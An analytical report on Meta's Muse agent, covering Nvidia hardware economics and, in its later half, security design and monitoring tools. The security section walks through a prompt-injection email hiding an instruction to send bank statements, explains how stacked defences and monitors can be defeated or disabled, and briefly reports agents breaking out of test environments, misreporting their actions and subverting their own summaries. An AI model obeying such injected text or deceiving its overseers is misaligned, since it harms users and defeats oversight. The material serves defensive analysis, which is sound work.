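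Meta could avoid waiting for a new grid connection by replacing older racks with Vera Rubin racks. For example, a hall with 20 megawatts for its racks could run 148 GB300 racks at 135 kW each, but only 100 Vera Rubin racks at 200 kW. About a third of the rack positions would be empty, and the number of GPUs would fall from about 10,700 to 7,200. The hall's total memory bandwidth would still rise by about 64%, because each new rack has much more of it. But Meta would lose the use of 148 working racks until it had somewhere else to put them.

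Press reports in 2024 and 2025 described overheating and leaks in early liquid-cooled racks of the previous generation, GB200. Nvidia's suppliers took months to fix these problems. Vera Rubin's hose-free trays have fewer places where a leak can start, but the building still needs pumps, pipes and heat exchangers that can handle more heat per rack. Meta's older data halls may not have them.

Acceptance testing comes last. Engineers check that every GPU, link and memory chip works, then run the rack at full load to find parts that fail only when hot. They also look for slow parts, then connect the rack to the network and repeat many of the tests with neighbouring racks.

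Kerravala reports that the largest data-centre operators brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time that Grace Blackwell took. Physical installation takes hours, so most of that month presumably went into testing and software. A Vera Rubin rack costs about $257 an hour whether or not it does useful work, so a month of waiting costs about $188,000 per rack, or about $1 billion for a gigawatt of racks. Operators should need less time for later racks, once they know the common faults.

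### AMD, Google and Meta's own chips

Meta has several alternatives to Nvidia. In February 2026, a week after the Nvidia agreement, AMD and Meta announced a plan for up to six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several generations. The first gigawatt was due to start shipping in the second half of 2026. Two million Rubin GPUs would need five gigawatts, so the AMD plan could be as large as the Nvidia one.

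Press reports in February 2026 described a multibillion-dollar deal for Meta to rent Google's TPU chips. Meta also designs its own chip, MTIA, with Broadcom. It first used MTIA to rank posts and advertisements, and later versions are also meant for language models. In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom announced a first commitment of more than a gigawatt of MTIA chips.

| Chip | Scale | Timing | Known connection to Muse |
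|---|---|---|---|
| AMD GPUs | Up to 6 GW | First gigawatt from the second half of 2026 | None, but Meta has served Llama on AMD chips |
| Google TPUs | A rental deal, according to press reports | Reported in February 2026 | An outside test ran Muse Spark Open on them |
| MTIA | More than 1 GW at first | Announced in April 2026 | None |

The TPU test shows that a large Muse model can run well on a competitor's chip, and Muse Glimmer runs on Apple laptops, so the Muse designs don't depend on anything that only Nvidia makes. But the test doesn't show that Meta runs the agent on competitors' chips, and the public evidence about the agent points only to Nvidia.

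Meta seems to need so much computing that it buys from every supplier that can deliver. SiliconANGLE took the February agreement with Nvidia as a sign of doubt about MTIA, which was reasonable at the time, since a company with a strong chip of its own might not need millions of someone else's. The Broadcom commitment two months later counts against that reading.

### What it takes to serve one model on different chips

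A model's weights are numbers that any chip with enough memory can store. Most of the work of moving a model to a different chip is in the software that runs it.

Engineers first need kernels for the new chip. Open software such as vLLM and PyTorch has versions for AMD GPUs and TPUs, so Meta wouldn't start from nothing. But poorly tuned software could leave much of the chip's speed unused, as with four-bit Muse Glimmer on the B300.

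The weights may also need a different number format. AMD's recent GPUs use MXFP4, an open four-bit format with the same 16 values as NVFP4 but a coarser scale factor, which must be a power of two and is shared by 32 weights instead of 16. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.011 was in a block whose largest weight was 0.030, and NVFP4 stored it as 0.010. With a scale factor of 1/128, MXFP4 would store it as about 0.0117, so the two chips would run very slightly different models.

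Differences this small rarely matter in a single token. But an agent makes many choices in a row, and when two options are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. In the Lisbon search, the agent might open the cheaper hotel's page first on one chip and the closer hotel's page first on the other. Both could be good results, so Meta can't test the new version by checking for identical text. It would have to run the same tasks many times on both chips and compare how many the agent completes on each.

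Meta would also have to choose the split and the batching again for each competing rack, and write kernels for a draft model if it uses one. Each new model would need some of this work on every kind of chip, and Meta released five Muse models between April and November, not counting updates to Spark.

Once the service is running, the scheduler should keep each conversation on one kind of chip. Different chips may use different layouts or number formats for the KV cache, so moving a conversation between them usually means reprocessing its whole history. At the end of the Lisbon search, that would take a Rubin GPU about half a second, which is acceptable if a data centre fails but wasteful if repeated after every web page.

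The cost of supporting several chips is easier to justify for a large service. Suppose a team of 50 engineers costs $25 million a year and makes Muse 20% cheaper to run on another chip. Meta would break even once it moved $125 million of yearly inference to that chip. If it moved $1 billion, it would save $175 million a year after paying the team. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning may explain why Meta can afford to support several chips when a smaller company can't.

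For training, Meta would probably run each large pretraining job on one company's chips and use other companies' chips for separate work, much as it could do with different generations of Nvidia chips.

### Does the agreement make Muse more dependent on Nvidia?

The October agreement may make Muse harder to move to other chips. Engineers from both companies will tune it for Nvidia's GPUs, links and number formats, and most of those gains won't carry over to an AMD GPU or an MTIA chip. If the joint work halves the cost of running Muse on Vera Rubin, a competitor's chip that was 20% cheaper before would be 60% more expensive afterwards, until someone tuned the software for it too.

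Renting doesn't reduce this dependence, because CoreWeave and Nebius will supply Nvidia hardware. The Next Web notes that Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius five days before Nebius's deal with Meta. Nvidia therefore has a stake in one of the companies Meta rents from, and it will also have one in Meta.

The other reading is that Meta buys from several suppliers and Nvidia is securing its share. Meta's agreements with AMD and Broadcom support this, as does the fact that Meta builds the same network switch around either a Broadcom or an Nvidia chip. TechSpot reported that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom had together shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, so Nvidia's rivals were also trying to strengthen their ties with Meta in the same week. The companies do not describe the October agreement as exclusive.

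The second reading is more convincing for Meta as a whole, because six gigawatts of AMD GPUs is far more than a company would order just to get a better price from Nvidia. The first fits the evidence better for Muse in the near term. Muse runs on Nvidia hardware now, Nvidia is the only supplier with a public agreement to optimize Muse, and no source connects AMD, Google or MTIA chips to it.

This could change quickly for inference. Meta could start with Ember, which is small and cheap to test. Even if only a fifth of Muse's requests ran on AMD GPUs or MTIA, Meta would have working software for the rest, and Nvidia would have to consider that when pricing its next racks.

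## Muse's existing protections, and the OpenShell and Sentry tools under discussion

Meta built its own protections into Muse before its October agreement with Nvidia. It has agreed only to "consider" working with Nvidia on OpenShell and Sentry, and much of what those tools do overlaps with Muse's existing protections.

### What can go wrong when an agent holds a user's accounts

An agent can act before the user notices anything wrong, whereas a user who gets bad advice from a chatbot still decides whether to follow it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a coworker's message, works out what the user might want to say and sends the reply on its own.

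Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in text that a model will read. Willison classes this technique, called prompt injection, as an attack on applications built on language models. The model receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which words are commands. An attacker could therefore send an email with instructions to forward the user's bank statements, and the agent might follow them.

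Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection, but training alone doesn't solve the problem. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison discussed 2025 research in which attackers thoroughly defeated each defence by adapting to it, and therefore expected no reliable defence any time soon. Models have improved since then, but Meta still designed Muse assuming that some attacks will fool the model.

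Willison recommended Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" as the best practical advice at the time. Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Muse needs all three to read a stranger's email, check the user's calendar and write back, so the rule requires a person or some other reliable check to supervise it.

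Stolen credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let a program into an account) can do more lasting damage than a single bad action. If the agent could read the user's email password, a prompt injection could make it send the password to an attacker, who could then use the account without going through Muse.

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. If a user asks Muse to clear out old travel emails, it might delete the tickets for next week's flight. Sheasha admits that giving an agent access to staff inboxes "didn't always work out as planned" and that Muse will still make mistakes.

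### How Meta isolates the agent

Each user's virtual machine shares an AMD server with others. It has two separate areas, which Sheasha describes as "two isolated security domains on one box". The runtime cell holds the harness, the user's working files and the programs that the agent runs. The other area holds Meta's security services and the user's more sensitive data.

The cell is a container, which separates a group of programs from the rest of an operating system without simulating another computer. The agent can have the administrator rights it needs to install software inside the cell, but Linux treats the cell's administrator as an ordinary user outside it. The cell has its own file system and network connection. Linux blocks some of the requests that programs in the cell make to its core, and the cell's administrator lacks the usual powers to inspect other programs' memory or reconfigure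 the network.

James, who examined files copied from a Muse machine, found that Muse processes videos in an additional sandbox with no network access. Video files from strangers are a common way to attack a computer, because the software that reads them is complicated.

Real credentials stay outside the cell. According to Mathrubhumi, the agent uses surrogate tokens, which stand for credentials without containing them. Software outside the cell presumably swaps in the real credential when a request leaves. Anthropic, which also builds agents, explains that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through an attacker, the user or unexpected behavior by the model. The single-use card numbers for purchases work on the same principle. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* that the payment service also guarantees free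 returns, which could help when the agent buys the wrong thing.

Surrogate tokens keep an attacker who controls the agent from stealing credentials, but not from misusing them. The attacker could still try to send email through Muse, for example.

Meta has two further checks for this, the safety classifiers and Sentinel. The classifiers run outside the cell and look for threats such as prompt injection. According to Mathrubhumi, Sentinel stops the agent before it makes a purchase, transfers money or sends an email, and asks the user to confirm.

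Because Sentinel shares a virtual machine with the agent, an attacker who escaped the cell and took over the whole machine might be able to disable Sentinel and reach the real credentials.

### One harmful email on its way through Muse

Suppose the user who planned the Lisbon trip asks Muse to check the morning's email for changes to the booking. One message appears to come from the hotel, but it ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to an unfamiliar address.

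The email service delivers the message to the virtual machine, where it is still only text. The harness then includes it in a request to the model. The safety classifiers inspect this request and may recognize the hidden instruction. The system could then reject the request or remove the message from it, though Sheasha's post doesn't specify what happens after every kind of finding.

If the classifiers miss the instruction, the model may still ignore it, because Meta trained it for this situation. If the model follows the instruction, it writes a command to search for the statements. The classifiers also inspect that response, where the attack is easier to detect because a search for bank statements has nothing to do with a hotel booking.

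If they miss this too, the harness runs the command inside the cell. The cell offers little protection here. It keeps the agent away from Meta's security services and from other users, but the statements may be among the user's working files, which the agent is supposed to read.

The agent then tries to send the email. Sentinel stops it, and the user's phone shows a request for approval. A user who sees bank statements addressed to a stranger will probably refuse, but one who has already approved 15 messages that day may tap "yes" without reading the address. Mathrubhumi also points out that an agent that needs approval for each message can work only as fast as its user responds.

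The attacker could also avoid email by asking the agent to put the information in a web form or a file that it shares online. Whether this works depends on which actions Sentinel treats as risky. Meta has to allow many ordinary web requests without asking the user, or the agent would be too tedious to use.

A rough calculation shows why Meta uses several layers of protection. Suppose the classifiers miss one in ten harmful emails, the model obeys one in ten of those, and Sentinel and the user together allow one in ten of the resulting actions. One in 1,000 harmful emails would then succeed, so if all 10 million account holders received one, 10,000 attacks would succeed.

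The layers can also fail together. If an attacker found wording that always fooled both the classifiers and the model, only the last check could stop the attacks, and a million of them would succeed. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the last check shouldn't depend on a model's judgement of the same text.

The hidden instruction could also outlast the task if the agent copied it into its notes about the user and read it again a week later. Willison describes a related problem at OpenAI, where some models in training deliberately subverted themselves in summaries of their own earlier work. Muse's safety checks should therefore cover the agent's own notes as well as text from strangers.

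### Serious flaws before and after the launch

Meta's engineers found several serious flaws in the weeks before the launch, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). At least one could have let a malicious user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive Meta databases. The problem was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg.

Such an escape is worse than a successful prompt injection because it can affect people other than the user whose agent the attacker controls. The server runs many users' virtual machines, and only the virtualization software keeps them apart. Some of the flaws were in the Linux software that Meta and other companies use for this, rather than in Muse's own code. At least one was related to a flaw that became public in July.

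Koebler's evidence includes internal posts, internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta. In a post of 18 September, Meta executives acknowledged "a sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the Linux virtualization software). They wrote that a programme to strengthen the service had begun on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted several weeks. Some of that work therefore continued while the public was using Muse.

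The engineers reduced the number of internal services that agents could reach and restricted the network addresses that Muse's servers could connect to. These changes help even against unknown flaws, because an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine can reach fewer systems.

The anonymous source called some of the protections "half-baked" and told Koebler that many senior engineers consider a massive data breach inevitable. That is one person's account of colleagues' opinions and is much weaker evidence than the executives' post. Koebler also notes that a security push before a major launch isn't unusual. Meta's spokesperson said the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

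Outside researchers have found more problems since the launch. At James's request, Muse sent him an archive of files that included agent logs and some SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers. James reported this to Meta, but didn't establish whether the keys still worked and didn't demonstrate an escape. The archive seems to contain the file system of the cell, where Meta expects the agent to have wide access. The concern is that, in an ordinary conversation, Muse could give out material Meta may not have wanted to release.

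Mathrubhumi also reports that, in tests before the launch, agents bypassed their restrictions while reading untrusted text and accessed private photos and personal records. It attributes this to another organization's analysis and gives few details, so it is hard to judge how serious the failures were.

Before the launch, Meta ran a private bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report flaws. It opened the programme to everyone on 8 September. The highest listed reward is up to $300,000, for an escape from the virtual machine. Meta also offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user. That is high for an attack on a single account, probably because a method that works on one user can work on many.

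### How OpenShell controls an agent

OpenShell is open-source software, available on GitHub, for running agents under fixed rules. It treats the agent as untrusted and enforces the rules in the surrounding software, so a prompt injection can't remove them by changing the model's behavior.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a central program, the gateway, and many sandboxes that each run an agent. The gateway stores the rules, user settings and credential records. Sandboxes can run in containers or virtual machines, on one person's computer or across a data centre. In each sandbox, a program called the supervisor sets up the restrictions and then launches the agent.

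It is unclear where the supervisor runs. According to the documentation, it runs inside every sandbox, but NVIDIA (2026) writes in an October article that it runs completely separately from the sandbox. The two descriptions may use "sandbox" differently or refer to different versions. Meta would need to know where it runs, because an attacker who breaks out of the agent's restrictions can more easily reach a supervisor that runs beside the agent.

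OpenShell applies its file rules before the agent starts. The operator lists the folders that the agent may read and those it may also change, and the agent can't open anything else. OpenShell enforces these rules with Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts a program's access to files. The operator has to create a new sandbox to change them. NVIDIA says OpenShell also filters the requests that programs make to the Linux kernel, much like the filter in Muse's cell.

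According to NVIDIA, OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection that its rules don't allow, whereas programs on an ordinary home computer can usually connect to any site. All traffic passes through a proxy, a program that forwards or blocks each request. The rules can take into account the request's destination, its contents and the program that made it. An operator could, for example, let the browser read pages on an airline's website but keep other programs from contacting it.

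Default blocking suits Muse less well than it suits a company agent that needs only a short list of known services, because Muse's users ask it to visit websites that neither they nor Meta could list in advance. Meta could allow reading on most sites and apply stricter rules to forms, uploads and payments, but a harmful request can look like an ordinary page visit.

The gateway and the supervisor hold the credentials. The supervisor adds them to a request only where the rules allow it, so the agent never needs the real key. The gateway can update credentials and network rules without restarting the sandbox. If an update fails, the supervisor keeps the last working settings, which avoids an interruption but could leave an old permission in force longer than the operator intended.

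Model requests follow a separate route. The agent sends them to a fixed local address, "inference.local", and OpenShell forwards them to the model the operator has chosen, so the agent can't use this address to contact a different model. According to NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, the router removes any credentials in the agent's request, adds the right ones and passes on only approved header fields, the labels that accompany a request. If the agent tries to reach another company's model directly, the ordinary network rules apply.

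Each gateway gives all its sandboxes the same provider and model. To use both Spark and Wonder for Muse, Meta would need several gateways or its own software behind the local address to choose a model for each request.

OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses mathematical logic to check that an agent's permissions stay within a limit the organization has set. Suppose Meta's limit bars agents from the company's internal network. If one rule allows a connection to a partner's server and another allows any connection that the server forwards, the prover might find that the two rules together break the limit. Testing could miss such a combination. The prover doesn't check whether the limit itself is sensible or whether a permitted email is a mistake.

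### The reference architecture

Nvidia presented a reference architecture for OpenShell at a conference in Berlin on 21 October, five days before the Meta announcement. A reference architecture is a recommended combination of hardware and software that customers can copy or adapt. In Nvidia's design, agents run on Vera CPUs, OpenShell enforces the rules, and Sentry runs on BlueField-4 processors. *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the design also includes Vera Rubin infrastructure and is meant for companies' own data centres and for edge systems, which are computers near the people or machines that use them.

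Its forerunner was the Open Agent Safety Platform, which NVIDIA (2026) introduced on 28 September, after Muse had launched. NVIDIA cited recent cases in which agents broke out of leading AI companies' test environments and some misreported what they had done. It concluded that monitoring should not depend on an agent's account of its own behaviour and should run where the agent can't interfere with it. Muse's design follows the first principle but only partly follows the second, because Sentinel and the agent share a virtual machine.

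NVIDIA reports that CoreWeave tested sandboxes on Vera against a leading x86 processor. On Vera, the sandboxes started more than three times as fast and completed a cycle of agent work 1.8 times as fast, and one rack could hold more than 11,000 of them at once. These results concern speed and capacity, so they are not evidence that the architecture stops attacks.

OpenShell works with common container software and virtual machines and doesn't depend on Vera, so Meta could try it on Muse's current AMD servers. Sentry needs BlueField-4, which Meta has promised to deploy, but Meta hasn't said which servers will use it.

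### What Sentry observes, and what it does with a finding

Nvidia's Sentry is unrelated to the company Sentry, whose software reports errors in websites and apps. The web page of Sheasha's post on Muse's safety contains technical tags from that company's software, but they are not a sign that Meta already uses Nvidia's tool.

The October release describes Sentry in two different ways. The body calls it a tool "for monitoring agent behavior", while the summary at the top lists it "for monitoring, structured, unstructured and graph data processing". Data processing doesn't fit Nvidia's other descriptions of Sentry. The summary may have combined two possible projects, one on monitoring and one on handling data, but neither company has explained the wording.

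Sentry runs on BlueField-4, separately from the server's own CPU and operating system (NVIDIA, 21 October 2026). It should therefore keep working even if an attacker has taken over the server.

One part of Sentry, DOCA Tower, inspects the agent's communications. These are normally encrypted, so Tower decrypts them and checks them against the operator's rules before passing them on. In the recommended layout, the agent has no other path to its model, so Tower can see the text the model receives and the commands it returns without relying on the agent's own reports.

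Another part, DOCA Argus, reads the memory of the agent's container or small virtual machine from outside. It can check whether the running programs match the approved versions and whether anything has altered them. According to NVIDIA, it can compare them with container hashes, which are short fingerprints of software, and with lists of approved components.

Argus would need different rules for Muse than for a fixed company program. Muse writes its own tools and installs others, so with a strict list of approved software, Argus would raise an alarm whenever the agent did something new for a user. Meta could apply the list to the harness and the security services, which shouldn't change between updates, and exclude the user's own programs.

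Sentry also uses AI models to classify the agent's communications and detect behaviour that drifts from its purpose. The models can work "inline", holding each message until they reach a verdict, or "out of band", examining a copy while the original continues. When Sentry finds a violation, it can quarantine the agent or block its access within milliseconds. It keeps tamper-evident records on BlueField-4, which investigators can use to reconstruct what happened.

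A check that takes a few milliseconds can be too slow if the message isn't held until the check finishes. A 10-kilobyte file of passwords takes about 0.08 milliseconds to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Out-of-band checks could stop a long attack or a large download, but only an inline check could stop such a small file from being sent.

Inline checks slow the agent down. If each takes 50 milliseconds and Sentry checks both the request and the response, the 20 model calls in the Lisbon search take two seconds longer (20 × 2 × 0.05). A user waiting for airline websites might not notice, but Muse's existing safety classifiers also examine these messages, and the delays could add up.

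Automatic quarantine also requires a very low rate of false alarms. If 10 million agents each made 100 model calls a day and Sentry wrongly flagged one call in 10,000, it would interrupt 100,000 legitimate tasks a day. Meta might reserve quarantine for clear violations, such as an attempt to reach its internal network, and send doubtful cases to Sentinel or the user.

It is unclear whether customers can already install Sentry as a finished product. NVIDIA has a product page for Sentry and describes its functions in the present tense, but points developers who want to experiment toward DOCA, the software collection Sentry is built on.

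### What the tools could add to Muse

The table compares Meta's layers of protection with Nvidia's descriptions of its tools. The possible additions are inferences, since neither company has published a design that combines the two.

| Danger | What Muse already has | What OpenShell could add | What Sentry could add | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in an email or web page | Model training and separate classifiers | Firm limits on what the agent can do afterwards | More classifiers, on separate hardware | Wording that fools all the models |
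| Stolen credentials | Real credentials stay outside the cell | Much the same protection | Inspection of the agent's traffic | Misuse of an account through Muse |
| Unapproved actions online | Sentinel and requests for approval | Rules for each program and site, with formal checks | Enforcement outside the virtual machine | Users who approve without reading |
| Escape from the cell | A restricted container | Similar restrictions | Memory checks from outside | Damage before detection |
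| Escape from the virtual machine | Fixes and fewer reachable services | Little, if the flaw is in the virtualization software | Network containment after the escape | Undiscovered flaws |
| An honest mistake | Approval for some actions | Smaller permissions for each task | A record of what happened | Harmful actions that the rules allow |

OpenShell overlaps most with what Meta has built. Both designs restrict files and system requests, keep credentials away from the agent and check its connections. Meta would have to rewrite or replace working software to adopt OpenShell, and new security software has its own bugs. The policy prover could be worth using on its own, because Muse's permissions change as users connect more services and as the agent writes its own connectors.

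Outsiders can also read OpenShell's code, but they know about Muse's protections mainly from Meta's description and users' findings. Open code lets more people, including attackers, look for flaws, and a company that uses it can benefit from fixes others make.

Sentry would more clearly add to Muse's existing protections because it runs on separate hardware. If an attacker used a flaw like those Koebler described to take over one of Muse's servers, every security program on that server, including Sentinel, could be compromised too. BlueField-4 could still restrict what the server sends to the rest of Meta's network, but it couldn't easily protect other users' data already stored there.

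Neither tool can determine what the user wants. If Muse emails bank statements to an accountant, the user may have asked for that, but sending the same files to a similar address may be theft. Rules and monitors can flag both emails, but telling them apart requires either access to the user's request, which Muse has, or asking the user, which Sentinel already does.

No independent security test of OpenShell or Sentry with Muse seems to be public. A useful test would send the same harmful emails and web pages to Muse with and without the Nvidia tools, then count successful attacks and wrongly blocked tasks and measure the added delay. It would also need to include attackers who know how the tools work, because defences that stop a fixed list of attacks can fail once an attacker adapts. The bug bounty provides some testing of this kind for Muse's current design.

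### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and network traffic, but a program has to decrypt the data before using it, and the server's operator can then read it in memory. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of a virtual machine so the software running the server can't read it. The processor can also produce a signed report of which software started inside the virtual machine, which lets a user's device check the machine before sending it any data.

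When Nvidia announced February's agreement, it said Meta had adopted Nvidia's confidential computing for private AI processing in WhatsApp, and that the companies were working to extend it to other Meta products. Muse hadn't launched then, and Nvidia didn't name it. The October announcement doesn't mention confidential computing. People can message Muse through WhatsApp, but their requests don't necessarily receive the same protection once they reach the agent.

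Mathrubhumi, citing Fast Company, reported in September that Meta would separately introduce encrypted "Confidential VMs" for Muse later in 2026, with only the user holding the decryption keys. It isn't clear whether Meta has kept to that schedule.

Such a machine would help against some of the dangers in the table. An attacker who escaped from one virtual machine and controlled the server couldn't simply read the memory of the others. The machine wouldn't stop prompt injection, because the agent inside has to read the decrypted email and can still follow malicious instructions in it.

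Muse also sends text from the user's machine to GPUs for inference, so those servers would need the same protection as that machine if Meta wanted to be unable to read the text at any point. Nvidia markets the Vera Rubin rack as able to protect data across its CPUs, GPUs and the links between them. That makes the new hardware relevant to this plan, although the October release doesn't connect the two.

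Confidential virtual machines could also conflict with Sentry. Argus reads the memory of the agent's environment from outside, and confidential computing encrypts that memory so outsiders can't read it. Tower has to decrypt the agent's traffic to inspect it. Meta would have to either do without part of the monitoring or make an exception for Sentry, which would weaken the promise that only the user holds the keys.
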